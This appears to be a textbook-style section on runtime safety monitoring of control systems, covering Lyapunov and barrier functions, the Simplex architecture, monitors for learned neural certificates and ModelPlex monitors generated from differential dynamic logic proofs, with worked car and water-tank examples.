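The platoon monitor checked the controller's settings against the frequency of a disturbance. Lyapunov and barrier functions instead give conditions on the vehicle's state, such as its position and speed, which most logs record. Each function assigns a number to every state. The proof consists of a few inequalities about that number, which a monitor can also evaluate on a trace. In this section, "stable" again has its general meaning rather than referring to string stability.

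### The conditions

Let *V* be a function of the state and *V*′ the rate at which it changes during a run. The plant's differential equations determine *V*′, so an engineer can calculate it for any state without driving the car. *V* is a Lyapunov function for a goal state if

- *V* is zero at the goal,
- *V* is positive everywhere else, and
- *V*′ is negative everywhere except at the goal.

Engineers often think of *V* as energy, like the energy a swinging pendulum loses to friction until it hangs still. If the conditions hold only near the goal, they prove stability only for runs that start close enough to it. In *Verifying Switched System Stability With Logic*, Tan, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) guarantee stability from every starting state by also requiring *V* to grow without limit as the state moves away from the goal.

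A barrier function proves safety instead. In the version that Yu and colleagues use, a function *B* must satisfy three conditions:

- *B* ≥ 0 at every initial state,
- *B* < 0 at every unsafe state, and
- *B*′ + *B* ≥ 0 wherever *B* ≥ 0.

They call the last condition the non-decreasing condition, but it allows *B* to decrease at a rate of up to *B*. After *t* seconds, *B* is still at least e^(−*t*) times its starting value, so it can't become negative, and the vehicle can't reach an unsafe state. The condition doesn't require the vehicle to approach any goal.

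A Lyapunov function *V* often provides a barrier function as well. For some number *c*, the states with *V* ≤ *c* form a level set, and no run leaves this set because *V* never rises. If the set contains every initial state and no unsafe one, *B* = *c* − *V* is a barrier function.

A monitor can therefore make two checks with the same *V*. The level-set check tests whether *V* ≤ *c* in the current row of the trace. The fall check tests whether *V* has fallen since the previous row.

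### A car returning to the centre of its lane

Suppose a car is *e* metres to the left of the centre of its lane and drifting left at *w* metres per second. Its controller steers so that

*e*′ = *w* and *w*′ = −*e* − 2*w*.

A Lyapunov function for this system is *V* = 1.5*e*² + *ew* + 0.5*w*². Its rate of change is (3*e* + *w*)*e*′ + (*e* + *w*)*w*′, and substituting the two equations gives *V*′ = −(*e*² + *w*²), which is negative everywhere except at the goal. *V* itself is positive everywhere except at the goal, because it equals *e*² + 0.5(*e* + *w*)².

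This form also shows that |*e*| is at most √*V*, so if the car must stay within 0.6 metres of the centre, the level set with *c* = 0.36 contains no unsafe state. A car at rest 0.40 metres from the centre has *V* = 0.240 and passes the level-set check. Since *V* can only fall, the car never gets more than √0.240, or 0.49 metres, from the centre.

If the same car is also drifting outwards at 0.3 metres per second, *V* is 0.405 and the check fails. This is a false alarm, since solving the equations shows the car would have turned back at 0.46 metres, well inside the limit. It happens because the level set is an ellipse that leaves out some states from which the controller would have recovered.

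### The Simplex architecture

Since the 1990s, engineers have used proven stability regions to decide when to stop relying on a complex controller. In *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) presented Simplex as a way to introduce new control software while a system keeps running. They demonstrated it on a plasma deposition process used in semiconductor manufacturing.

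A Simplex system has a complex controller that performs well but is unverified, a simple controller with a proof, and a monitor, called the decision module, that can switch from the complex controller to the simple one.

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the idea with sorting. A fast, unverified sorting program is safe to use if a checker tests whether its output is in order and a slow, verified program takes over when the output is wrong or late. A steering command is harder to check because there may be no way to tell whether it is correct, but it is enough to know that the simple controller can still recover from the state that follows.

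Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller runs new, complex software. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. When the normal controller is in use, the aircraft should stay within the secondary controller's stability envelope.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues, 2017) describes how the first Simplex designs calculated that envelope. The engineer approximates the plant with linear equations, *x*′ = *Ax* + *Bu*, where *x* is the state and *u* the command, and writes the safety limits as linear constraints. An optimisation program then finds a gain matrix *K* for the simple controller *u* = *Kx*, and a matrix *P*. The function *x*ᵀ*Px* is a Lyapunov function for the simple controller, and every state with *x*ᵀ*Px* < 1 satisfies the safety limits. If the constraints include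 the sensor and actuator limits, the simple controller can also operate inside this set without exceeding those limits. Designers have applied the method to systems as complicated as the automated landing of an F-16.

In the lane example, the simple controller has gains −1 and −2, and *x*ᵀ*Px* is *V*/0.36. A neural network or any other program may steer while *V* stays below 0.36. When *V* approaches 0.36, the simple controller takes over.

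The switch has to happen before the state crosses the boundary, but the monitor measures the state only at sampling times. One common solution, according to *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), is to shrink the set by a margin that depends on how fast the state can change and the length of the time step. If the complex controller in the lane example can produce a lateral acceleration of up to 2 m/s² in either direction, *V* can rise by up to about 2.4 per second inside the set. If the monitor samples every 0.1 seconds, the threshold must drop from 0.36 to about 0.12, and even the car at rest 0.40 metres from the centre fails the check. Sampling every 0.03 seconds gives a threshold of about 0.29, and the car passes.

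This margin assumes the worst possible command. Abdi and colleagues also describe a rule that uses more information. It computes which states the vehicle could reach if the complex controller ran for one more interval and the simple controller then took over permanently. If any of those states violates a safety limit, the simple controller takes over immediately.

Researchers have also tried other ways to enlarge the region. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that a fixed Lyapunov ellipsoid takes little computation to check but is conservative for nonlinear systems. Yang, Islam and colleagues, in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, instead use barrier functions to find the recoverable states. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and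 Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) derives the switching condition automatically and reports that it isn't overly conservative. The system in that paper also stayed safe when an attacker interfered with its neural controller.

Researchers have also applied Simplex to small ground vehicles. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) bases its switching condition on a level set of a Lyapunov function, and *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) tests a safety monitor around neural networks on a pendulum and a small rover. In *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, Adhikary and Dey (2026) object that existing backup controllers are designed without a deadline for bringing the system back on course. Some Lyapunov functions do imply a deadline. In the lane example, *V*′ is always at most −0.58*V*, so *V* at least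 halves every 1.2 seconds under the simple controller.

### What Simplex takes for granted

The decision module protects only against faults in the complex controller. Abdi and colleagues point out that the guarantee no longer holds if an operating system crash stops the decision module or the simple controller. They use a hardware timer to restart the whole computer when a critical task is late. This works only if the restart is fast enough for the critical tasks to run again before their deadlines.

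A change in the vehicle itself is harder to deal with. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) explains that physical damage can invalidate the safety envelope, because engineers calculated it for the undamaged plant. One example in the paper is a cart whose damaged wheels cause more friction than the model allows for.

This can happen in the lane example if ice halves the effect of steering, so that *w*′ = −0.5*e* − *w*. When *e* = 0.3 metres and *w* = 0.4 metres per second, *V* is 0.335 and the level-set check passes. *V* would then fall at 0.25 per second on a dry road, but on the ice it rises at 0.135 per second. Half a second later it is 0.375, outside the set, even though the simple controller has been steering throughout. The car happens to turn back at 0.48 metres, but the proof no longer guarantees this.

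Wang and colleagues add a second monitor that estimates how far the plant has departed from its model. The system switches to a robust version of the simple controller if the estimate exceeds a threshold or if the state is about to leave the envelope. They prove safety for a limited class of physical failures whose effects have known bounds, assuming that the sensors and actuators do not fail.

The fall check is a simpler way to detect such a change. In the icy example, it would detect the rise in *V* while the state was still inside the level set. However, the check is valid only while the proved controller is driving. Under Simplex, the complex controller may raise *V* as long as *V* stays below the threshold, for example to move around a parked car.

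### How sensor noise defeats the fall check

On a dry road, the car that starts at rest 0.40 metres from the centre has *V* = 0.240. After 0.1 seconds *V* is 0.224, a fall of 0.016. Now suppose the position sensor can be wrong by 1 centimetre in either direction, while *w* is exact. Suppose also that the sensor reads 1 centimetre too low at the first sample and too high by the same amount at the second.

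Near this state, *V* changes by about 3*e* + *w*, or 1.2, per metre of error in *e*. Each centimetre of error therefore shifts *V* by about 0.012, and the two errors together shift the difference by 0.024, which is more than the true fall in *V*. In the log, *V* rises from 0.228 to 0.236, and the monitor reports a violation although the controller and the plant behaved as the proof requires.

The table repeats the calculation for longer intervals, always with the two errors in the least favourable directions.

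| Interval (s) | True *V* at second sample | True change | Shift from noise | Measured change | Fall check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.224 | −0.016 | 0.024 | +0.008 | **false alarm** |
| 0.2 | 0.208 | −0.032 | 0.023 | −0.009 | pass |
| 0.5 | 0.162 | −0.078 | 0.022 | −0.056 | pass |
| 1.0 | 0.097 | −0.143 | 0.019 | −0.123 | pass |

The true decrease in the Lyapunov function grows with the interval between the readings being compared, but the noise hardly changes. The two are equal at about 0.15 seconds, and over a full second the noise no longer matters. Sampling faster therefore makes the decrease check less reliable unless the monitor also averages its readings or compares readings that are further apart.

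Alternatively, the monitor can report only rises above a tolerance of 0.024. This removes the false alarm, but at ten samples per second it would let *V* climb from 0.24 to 0.48 within a second without any report. With samples one second apart, the same tolerance allows a rise of only 0.024 in that second. But the longer interval delays the verdict, and *V* can rise and fall again between the two samples.

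No interval is long enough close to the goal, because the fall in *V* shrinks with the square of the error *e*, while the effect of the noise shrinks only in proportion to *e*. For a car at rest 4 centimetres from the centre, *V* is 0.0024, and the same sensor errors can make *V* appear to rise even after a full second. A sensible fall check therefore stops some distance from the centre and treats everything closer as the goal.

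Noise affects the level-set check much less, because the check uses a single row and doesn't subtract two nearly equal numbers. At the start of this run, *V* is 0.12 below the threshold, ten times the effect of a 1-centimetre error. On a real car, an engineer would lower the threshold by the largest error in *V* that noise can cause.

### Monitoring a learned certificate

The function *V* in the lane example comes with a proof. For vehicles with complicated or unknown dynamics, researchers often train a neural network controller together with a second network, called a certificate, which is a candidate Lyapunov or barrier function. Training penalizes the certificate at every sampled state where one of its conditions fails. This pushes both networks towards satisfying the conditions but doesn't prove that the conditions hold at states between the samples.

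Yu and colleagues built two monitors for such pairs. They assumed that the equations of the plant are unknown and that one can only run the system and watch. The first, the Certificate Policy Monitor or CertPM, reads each new state and reports a violation if the state is unsafe or if the certificate breaks one of its conditions there. To check the rate of change, it uses the finite difference

(*B*(*x*ₙ₊₁) − *B*(*x*ₙ)) / (*t*ₙ₊₁ − *t*ₙ)

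in place of *B*′. For Lyapunov functions it uses the same formula with *V*.

The error of this estimate is at most ½Δ*t*(*C*_B *L*_f + *C*_f *L*_B)*C*_f, where Δ*t* is the sampling period and the four constants bound the size and variation of the certificate and the dynamics. The paper's conclusion that small intervals give good precision holds for exact observations, but the lane example shows that shorter intervals can increase the error when observations are noisy. At 0.1 seconds, sampling adds almost nothing to the error in the estimated slope, while noise adds as much as 0.24 per second, when the true slope is −0.16. At 1 second the two errors are about equal, at 0.017 and 0.019. The bound is also hard to evaluate when the dynamics are unknown, because two of its constants describe them.

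The other monitor, the Predictive Policy Monitor (PredPM), handles only safety. It estimates how soon the vehicle could reach an unsafe state, *B* could become negative, and the non-decreasing condition could fail. For each estimate, it searches for the accelerations, within a physical limit, that would cause the violation soonest. It warns when the remaining time falls below the thresholds the user has chosen.

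Both monitors were tested in simulation. In one task, a delivery drone had to reach its destination among 1,024 other drones. In the other, a ship shared a river with 32 other ships. The monitors received a state every 0.1 seconds. The training program then used the states with violations to retrain the networks, a step called "repair" in the paper.

The table shows the drone's results, averaged over 50 further runs. In the baseline, the monitor watched only the controller and collected states in which the drone was already unsafe. The last column gives the PredPM setting that collected the most violations.

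| Measure | Before repair | Repair with baseline | Repair with CertPM | Repair with PredPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time outside unsafe states | 93.99% | 96.61% | 99.13% | 99.09% |
| Time with *B* ≥ 0 | 87.03% | – | 100% | 100% |
| Time non-decreasing condition holds | 45.38% | – | 90.66% | 91.67% |
| Violations collected | – | 878 | 548 | 1,000 |

CertPM collected fewer violations than the baseline but reduced unsafe time more, from 6.01% to 0.87%, compared with 3.39% for the baseline. This is probably because many of CertPM's examples come from before a collision, when a different command could still help. In the sample runs plotted in the paper, PredPM's estimate for the barrier also gave a warning earlier than its estimate for the unsafe states.

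These certificates are learned, so a violation may reflect an error in the certificate rather than in the controller. Before repair, the non-decreasing condition failed about 55% of the time, but the drone was unsafe only 6% of the time. The drone was therefore not in an unsafe state for at least 89% of the time the condition failed, and a person watching these alarms during a flight would soon learn to ignore them.

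The ship's controller was safe almost 100% of the time from the beginning, but its barrier function violated its conditions far more often than the controller was unsafe. Yu and colleagues therefore retrained only the barrier function, which then produced far fewer violations. If the function had been proved and the sensors had been accurate, the same alarms would have been caused by the vehicle, its surroundings or an error in the controller's code.

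A learned certificate is still not a proof after repair. For the drone, the learned Lyapunov function's decreasing condition held 83.13% of the time before repair and 91.32% afterwards, an improvement that took 25,000 monitored runs. According to the paper, the method gives no guarantee for the repaired controller and works best when the original is already safe at least 90% of the time. The paper leaves the use of PredPM on deployed systems to future work. It also distinguishes the method from shielding, in which a monitor switches to a safe backup controller. The section on a neural highway driver discusses shielding further.

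### Lyapunov proofs by machine

When the equations of the plant are known, a program can check the Lyapunov conditions for every state instead of only a sample of states. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Creating and Verifying Stable AI-Controlled Systems in a Rigorous, Flexible Way* reports on neural network robot controllers with such stability guarantees. A proved neural Lyapunov function supports the same two checks as the quadratic one in the lane example, but the monitor has to evaluate a network for every row.

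For functions given by formulas, Tan and Platzer use differential dynamic logic (dL), a logic for proving properties of systems that mix discrete decisions with continuous motion. Earlier tools verified the inequalities for *V* and relied on the engineer to know that they imply stability. Tan and Platzer state stability as a dL formula and use KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for dL, to derive it from the inequalities. This matters for less common kinds of stability, where it is easy to choose slightly wrong inequalities.

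Tan, Mitsch and Platzer extended the work to systems that switch between several controllers. Such systems need their own proof because switching between stable controllers can produce an unstable system. This includes Simplex designs that repeatedly hand control back and forth. One remedy is a single Lyapunov function that decreases under every controller. *Switched Systems as Hybrid Programs* (2021) demonstrates another, which uses a different function for each controller and a minimum time between switches.

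In that paper's example, the functions are 2*x*₁² + *x*₂² and *x*₁² + 2*x*₂². Where one of them equals 1, the other can be as high as 2, so a switch can double the value of the function in use. If each function falls by more than half before the next switch, the overall trend is still downwards. The minimum time between switches is also convenient to check at runtime, because it requires logging only the switch times.

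KeYmaera X can now search for Lyapunov functions and complete the stability proof automatically for standard kinds of switching. The search is numerical and can return a function that is slightly wrong, but the prover checks every candidate exactly, so a search error can't lead to a false theorem. For a cruise controller that switches between accelerating, ordinary braking, emergency braking and fine speed control, Tan and colleagues had to correct the numerically generated candidates before the proof was sound.

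Both of these lines of work aim at proofs. A monitor can't directly check the conclusion of a stability theorem, but it can check a formula from the proof. To prove that the state stays within ε of the goal, Tan and colleagues use the invariant *V* < *W*, where *W* is small enough that the relevant part of the level set lies within that distance. Checking this invariant is the same level-set check as before, and Simplex designs have long used such sets as monitors.

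The requirement that *V* stay below *W* is a safety property, and KeYmaera X has a general method, ModelPlex, for generating monitors from safety proofs. Platzer (2019) describes ModelPlex in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, and the next section covers it.

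## ModelPlex: generating a monitor from a safety proof

In the previous section, an engineer had to pick a formula from the proof and work out by hand how much margin it needed between samples. ModelPlex automates this work for safety proofs. It takes a safety theorem in differential dynamic logic (dL), derives a formula to check at run time, and proves that passing the check implies safety. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) describes the method and its implementation in KeYmaera X.

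### A car that must stay above zero

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) introduces dL with the simple example of a car that moves along a line. The car starts at a positive position *p* and must keep *p* > 0. Its controller picks a velocity *v* at least once every *T* seconds, and each choice takes effect immediately.

In dL, a model of such a system is a hybrid program. Hybrid programs combine ordinary program statements with differential equations:

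| Statement | Effect |
|---|---|
| *x* := *e* | sets *x* to the value of *e* |
| *x* := * | sets *x* to an arbitrary number |
| ?*Q* | continues if *Q* is true, otherwise aborts the run |
| {*x*′ = *f*(*x*) & *Q*} | lets *x* follow the differential equation for any length of time, as long as *Q* stays true |
| α; β | runs α, then β |
| α ∪ β | runs either α or β |
| α* | repeats α any number of times, including zero |

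The model of the car has two parts, a controller and a plant:

- ctrl: *v* := *; ?(*p* + *Tv* > 0)
- plant: *t* := 0; {*p*′ = *v*, *t*′ = 1 & *t* ≤ *T*}

The controller may pick any velocity that would leave the car at a positive position after *T* seconds. The car then moves at that velocity, and the clock *t* ensures that the controller runs again within *T* seconds. The program does not specify how the controller chooses, so a proof about the program covers every controller whose choices pass the test. Prebet and colleagues call such a description a control envelope.

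Formulas in dL can refer to the runs of a program. The formula [α]*P* means that *P* is true after every run of α, and ⟨α⟩*P* means that *P* is true after at least one run. With ∧ for "and", the safety theorem for the car is

*T* > 0 ∧ *p* > 0 → [(ctrl; plant)*] *p* > 0.

If the car starts at a positive position, its position will still be positive after any number of control cycles. The proof uses the invariant *T* > 0 ∧ *p* > 0. After *t* seconds of motion the car is at *p* + *vt*. If *v* is zero or positive, this is at least *p*. If *v* is negative, the position is lowest at *t* = *T*, and the controller's test guarantees that *p* + *Tv* is positive. A cycle that starts with *p* > 0 therefore also ends with *p* > 0.

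In the first section's terms, the test in ctrl is the condition C, the differential equation and the time limit are among the assumptions A, and *p* > 0 is the property P.

### The monitor for the car

A ModelPlex monitor relates the values before a step to the values after it, which carry a plus sign. For the car's controller, the formula is

*p*⁺ = *p* ∧ *p* + *Tv*⁺ > 0 ∧ *t*⁺ = 0.

The controller must leave the position unchanged, choose a velocity that passes the test, and reset the clock.

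Suppose the car is at *p* = 2 metres and *T* is 0.5 seconds. A command of −3 m/s gives 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is positive, so the monitor accepts it. A command of −5 m/s gives 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, so the monitor rejects it. The car is still safe at that point, but at −5 m/s it would reach zero after 0.4 seconds, possibly before the controller runs again. The system can send *v* = 0 instead, which always passes because *p* is positive.

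Some rejections turn out to be unnecessary. If the controller ran again after 0.3 seconds, the car would be at 0.5 metres and could still stop. The monitor has to allow for the full half second because the theorem sets only an upper limit on the time between decisions.

### Why not check the safety condition itself?

Mitsch and Platzer (2018) point out that monitoring *p* > 0 directly doesn't work for a physical system, because once the property is violated, it's too late to try a different command. This simpler approach can be enough for ordinary software, which can suspend itself when it violates a critical property and let other code handle the problem.

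The 2016 paper explains the problem with a water tank. The level *x* must stay between 0 and a maximum *m*, and at least every ε seconds the controller chooses a flow *f*, which is negative when the tank drains. The model is

- ctrl: *f* := *; ?(−1 ≤ *f* ≤ (*m* − *x*)/ε)
- plant: *t* := 0; {*x*′ = *f*, *t*′ = 1 & *x* ≥ 0 ∧ *t* ≤ ε}.

Suppose the tank holds at most 10 litres, the controller runs every 2 seconds, and the level is 9.5 litres. The test then allows an inflow *f* of at most 0.25 litres per second. If a faulty controller commands 1 litre per second, the test fails before the valve opens. A check of 0 ≤ *x* ≤ *m* would pass at that point because the level is still within its limits. The tank would overflow half a second later, and the check would fail only at the next sample.

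Checking the proof's invariant doesn't solve this. In the tank, the invariant is again 0 ≤ *x* ≤ *m*, so the check is the same. In other systems, the invariant is stricter than the safety condition and fails earlier. But the proof only covers states where the invariant holds, so once it fails, even the proved controller may be unable to keep the system safe.

The invariant can also hold while the system departs from its model. If a valve sticks and the level is 5 litres when it should be 3, the invariant still holds, but the safety proof no longer applies to this tank. To detect the fault, a monitor has to check whether the model could have produced the later state from the earlier one.

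### From a pair of states to arithmetic

Let α be one control cycle, ctrl followed by plant. Suppose the sensors record a state ν and then a state ω. This step fits the model if some run of α* leads from ν to ω. In other words, the pair (ν, ω) belongs to the transition relation of α*, the set of start and end state pairs for all its runs.

This set is infinite, so a computer can't look the pair up in a list. But dL can express the same condition as a formula,

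⟨α*⟩(*x* = *x*⁺),

where *x* stands for all the variables that the program changes. The formula is true if at least one run of the model, starting from the old values, ends at the new ones. Mitsch and Platzer prove that this is equivalent to membership in the transition relation. Their 2018 paper gives a small example with the equation *x*′ = *x*² + *x*. A program that follows this equation can get from 2 to 3, but from 2 it can never reach a smaller number.

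The formula would be a perfect monitor if it were practical to evaluate, but it contains loops, arbitrary choices and differential equations, so a computer would have to search for a suitable run during every control cycle. ModelPlex removes these constructs beforehand with proof steps in dL.

It begins by replacing α* with α, since a step that one cycle explains is also a step that some number of cycles explains. After that, each statement has its own rule. For the controller of the car, followed by the clock reset, the starting formula is

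⟨*v* := *; ?(*p* + *Tv* > 0); *t* := 0⟩ (*p* = *p*⁺ ∧ *v* = *v*⁺ ∧ *t* = *t*⁺).

1. An arbitrary assignment becomes "there is some *v*", written ∃*v*. This leaves ∃*v* ⟨?(*p* + *Tv* > 0); *t* := 0⟩ (…).
2. A test becomes a condition that must also hold: ∃*v* (*p* + *Tv* > 0 ∧ ⟨*t* := 0⟩ (…)).
3. An ordinary assignment becomes a substitution: ∃*v* (*p* + *Tv* > 0 ∧ *p* = *p*⁺ ∧ *v* = *v*⁺ ∧ 0 = *t*⁺).
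4. The only *v* that can equal *v*⁺ is *v*⁺ itself, so the quantifier disappears: *p* + *Tv*⁺ > 0 ∧ *p*⁺ = *p* ∧ *t*⁺ = 0.

The result is the car's monitor from above.

A differential equation takes more work. In the tank, the prover replaces *x*′ = *f* with its solution, a level of *x* + *fd* after *d* seconds. The formula then requires some duration *d* for which this level equals *x*⁺, with the level and the clock within their limits at every moment up to *d*. The recorded clock value *t*⁺ supplies the duration. To remove "at every moment", the prover uses quantifier elimination, a procedure that turns a formula about all or some real numbers into an equivalent one without quantifiers. The level changes at a constant rate, so it is enough to check it at both ends. The monitor for a complete cycle of the tank is

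−1 ≤ *f*⁺ ≤ (*m* − *x*)/ε ∧ *x*⁺ = *x* + *f*⁺*t*⁺ ∧ *x* ≥ 0 ∧ *x* + *f*⁺*t*⁺ ≥ 0 ∧ 0 ≤ *t*⁺ ≤ ε.

Such a formula is easy to get wrong when written by hand. Someone who sees *t* := 0 in the program might require *t*⁺ = 0. This is correct for the car's monitor, which runs before the car moves, but not for the tank's, where the clock has been running since the reset. An equally easy mistake is to check *x* ≥ 0 at only one end of the interval.

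In effect, the prover tries to prove that for every pair of states, some run of the model leads from the first to the second. It can't finish the proof, because most pairs aren't linked this way, and the arithmetic conditions left unproved become the monitor. At run time, the program substitutes the measured values into these conditions. If they hold, the proof is complete for that step.

This division puts the slow computation before the drive. Deciding whether an arithmetic formula holds for all real numbers can take time doubly exponential in its size, while evaluating it for given numbers takes time proportional to its size. Rounding errors could still produce a wrong result, so Mitsch and Platzer evaluate the formula with intervals that contain the true values. The monitor accepts a step only if the formula holds for every value in the intervals.

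The finished formula implies ⟨α*⟩(*x* = *x*⁺), but the reverse doesn't always hold, so a monitor may reject a step that the model allows. For example, if the log is missing a record, two consecutive rows can span two control cycles with different commands, which the model allows but no single cycle could produce.

ModelPlex produces three kinds of monitor in this way, for different points in the control cycle. To state their theorems, write the safety theorem as

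Init → [(ctrl; plant)*] Safe,

with *J* for the invariant used in its proof and *H* for the condition that limits the plant's motion, such as *x* ≥ 0 ∧ *t* ≤ ε in the tank. The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies".

### The model monitor

The model monitor compares the current measurement with the previous one, using the formula χₘ = ⟨α*⟩(*x* = *x*⁺). It runs at the start of each control cycle, before the controller. Its correctness theorem covers a whole sequence of measured states ν₀, ν₁, …, νₙ:

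if ν₀ ⊨ Init and (νᵢ, νᵢ₊₁) ⊨ χₘ for every *i* < *n*, then νₙ ⊨ Safe.

If the system starts in a permitted state and every step passes the monitor, the current state is safe. This is because each passing step corresponds to a run of the model, these runs join into one long run, and the safety theorem covers all runs. The same argument shows that the current state satisfies *J*.

For the car, the proof steps give *p* + *Tv*⁺ > 0 ∧ *p*⁺ = *p* + *v*⁺*t*⁺ ∧ 0 ≤ *t*⁺ ≤ *T*. The middle condition is the same kind of check as the one on A in the car-following log.

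The theorem assumes that relevant quantities outside the program, such as *T*, stay constant, and engineers can add checks for this. Irrelevant quantities, such as the tank's water temperature, may change.

The monitor fires after a departure from the model has affected the physical system, so the system may already be unsafe. It can also fire when the departure is harmless. For example, if the controller keeps the drain open on an empty tank, the real level stays at zero but the formula predicts a negative level, so the monitor reports a violation. Mitsch and Platzer recommend revising the model if violations are frequent.

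### The controller monitor

The controller monitor compares the state before the controller runs with the state it proposes, before the command reaches the actuators. Its formula is χ_c = ⟨ctrl⟩(*x* = *x*⁺ ∧ *H*), and the check for *p* = 2 metres above was an example. With ν for the state before the decision and ν̃ for the state after it, the theorem is:

if ν ⊨ *J* and (ν, ν̃) ⊨ χ_c, then ctrl allows the step from ν to ν̃, ν̃ ⊨ *J*, and plant can run from ν̃.

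If the command fails the check, the system discards it and sends a fallback command, as in Simplex. Here the switching condition follows directly from the safety proof.

The theorem requires *J* to hold before the decision, which the model monitor establishes. The theorem also does not cover how a real vehicle responds to the command. The command keeps the vehicle safe until the next cycle only if the vehicle moves as the plant model predicts.

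### The prediction monitor

To deal with a vehicle that doesn't quite follow its model, the prediction monitor checks a command against all the ways in which reality might depart from the model before the next cycle. Write plant_δ for a version of the plant in which each rate of change may differ from the model by up to δ:

*f*(*x*) − δ ≤ *x*′ ≤ *f*(*x*) + δ, for at most ε seconds.

The monitor's formula is χ_p = ⟨ctrl⟩(*x* = *x*⁺ ∧ *H* ∧ [plant_δ] *J*). It combines both kinds of statement about runs: some run of the controller must explain the command, and every disturbed motion that follows must preserve the invariant. The theorem guarantees that

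if ν ⊨ *J* and (ν, ν̃) ⊨ χ_p, then ω ⊨ *J* for every state ω that plant_δ can reach from ν̃.

If the car's actual velocity can differ from the commanded one by up to δ, the position after *T* seconds could be as low as *p* + *T*(*v*⁺ − δ), so this value must be positive. With δ = 0.5 m/s, the commanded velocity at 2 metres must exceed −3.5 m/s instead of −4 m/s.

The table shows the three monitors' verdicts for the car at 2 metres. It also lists where the car would be after half a second if the system sent the command regardless of the verdicts.

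| Command (m/s) | Actual velocity (m/s) | Controller monitor | Prediction monitor | Position after 0.5 s (m) | Model monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3.0 | −3.0 | pass | pass | 0.50 | pass |
| −3.0 | −3.4 | pass | pass | 0.30 | **fail** |
| −3.0 | −4.2 | pass | pass | −0.10 | **fail** |
| −3.8 | −3.8 | pass | **fail** | 0.10 | pass |
| −5.0 | −5.0 | **fail** | **fail** | −0.50 | **fail** |

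If the car moves at −3.4 m/s instead of −3 m/s, it is still safe when the model monitor detects the difference, because the prediction monitor had allowed for an error of that size. At −4.2 m/s the error is larger than δ, and the alarm comes too late. The prediction monitor also rejects the command of −3.8 m/s because the actual velocity could have been as low as −4.3 m/s, although the command would have been harmless here.

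The guarantee's usefulness therefore depends on δ, which the proof can't supply and an engineer has to estimate from tests of the real vehicle. A value that is too small leaves the car unprotected, and one that is too large makes the monitor reject ordinary commands. Some bound is necessary because no command would be provably safe if the real system could depart from the model by any amount between two samples.

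### A simulated water tank

Mitsch and Platzer tested the model and controller monitors together in a simulation of the tank. The controller ran every 2 seconds, and the maximum level was 1. At 4 seconds the controller commanded too much inflow. The controller monitor rejected the command, and the fail-safe action drained the tank instead. Normal operation then continued until 12 seconds, when a disturbance began to add 0.05 to the flow.

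The controller's commands were acceptable during the disturbance, so the controller monitor did not fire. By 14 seconds the level was 0.1 higher than the model predicted, and the model monitor fired. Nothing else would have detected the disturbance. The fail-safe action kept the tank from overflowing, but only because the disturbance was small. Without the controller monitor, detecting the unsafe command would have taken another control cycle, and the water would already have been flowing.

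### Equalities need slack

The condition *p*⁺ = *p* + *v*⁺*t*⁺ requires the measured position to match the prediction exactly, which will almost never happen on a real vehicle. Platzer gives the example of a bouncing ball, proving that a ball dropped from height *H* never rises above *H* in a model where it loses no speed when it bounces. A ball dropped from 1 metre hits the ground at 4.4 m/s, so the monitor requires it to leave at the same speed. A real ball might leave at 3.5 m/s, and the monitor would then report a violation, which is a false alarm because the ball stays well below *H*.

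A more general model helps. Platzer's lecture slides, *Verified Models & Verified Runtime Validation*, give the theorem for a ball that keeps a fraction *c* of its speed at each bounce, for any *c* from 0 to 1. But the monitor contains the condition *v*⁺ = −*cv*, so it accepts only a ball that keeps exactly the fraction *c*. For the monitor to accept real balls, the model would have to allow a range of fractions, which would turn the equality into a pair of inequalities.

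Mitsch and Platzer do this for the tank by adding limits on flow disturbance, clock drift and sensor error. The new monitor accepts a measurement if some constant disturbance within the limits explains it. Real disturbances fluctuate, but a constant disturbance equal to their average leads to the same final level.

If the car's velocity could be off by up to 0.5 m/s, the monitor would accept any position between 0.25 and 0.75 metres after half a second at −3 m/s, instead of only 0.5 metres. The safety theorem must then hold for this less predictable car, so the controller's test has to become *p* + *T*(*v* − 0.5) > 0, the same restriction that the prediction monitor imposed. Mitsch and Platzer suggest keeping an ideal plant in the safety proof and putting the disturbance into the prediction monitor, where it is easier to handle because the monitor concerns only one cycle. Sensor error, covered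 in a later section, makes the comparison harder because the true state never appears in the log.

### What happens between samples

The safety theorem covers every moment of the modeled drive, because a differential equation in a hybrid program may stop at any time and [α] applies to every possible stopping point. But a monitor receives measurements only at sample times. If a gust pushed the car below zero and back to its predicted position within half a second, the model monitor would accept the step.

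If the disturbance bound is correct, the prediction monitor's theorem covers every state that the disturbed plant can reach within ε seconds, including those between sample points. Without a bound, ModelPlex still generates correct tests at the sample points, but Mitsch and Platzer describe the fallback as best-effort mitigation rather than guaranteed safety.

### Every rejection needs a fallback

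A safety theorem of this kind doesn't guarantee that the controller always has a permitted command. Suppose someone replaced the car's test with one that no velocity can pass. Every control cycle would abort, and the theorem would still be true, because [α] concerns only runs that finish. The monitor would reject every command, and the controller would have no permitted alternative to send. Engineers have to show separately that a permitted command always exists.

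In the car it is *v* = 0, and in the tank it is *f* = 0, which passes whenever the level is at most *m*. A disturbance can invalidate such a choice. If the car's velocity can be off by 0.5 m/s, the command *v* = 0 fails the prediction monitor once the car is within 0.25 metres of zero. A command of 0.5 m/s still works, because then the car can't move backwards.

Mitsch and Platzer (2018) define a fallback as any program whose commands always pass the controller monitor. They prove that if *J* holds and the fallback replaces a rejected command before it takes effect, *J* still holds after the motion that follows.

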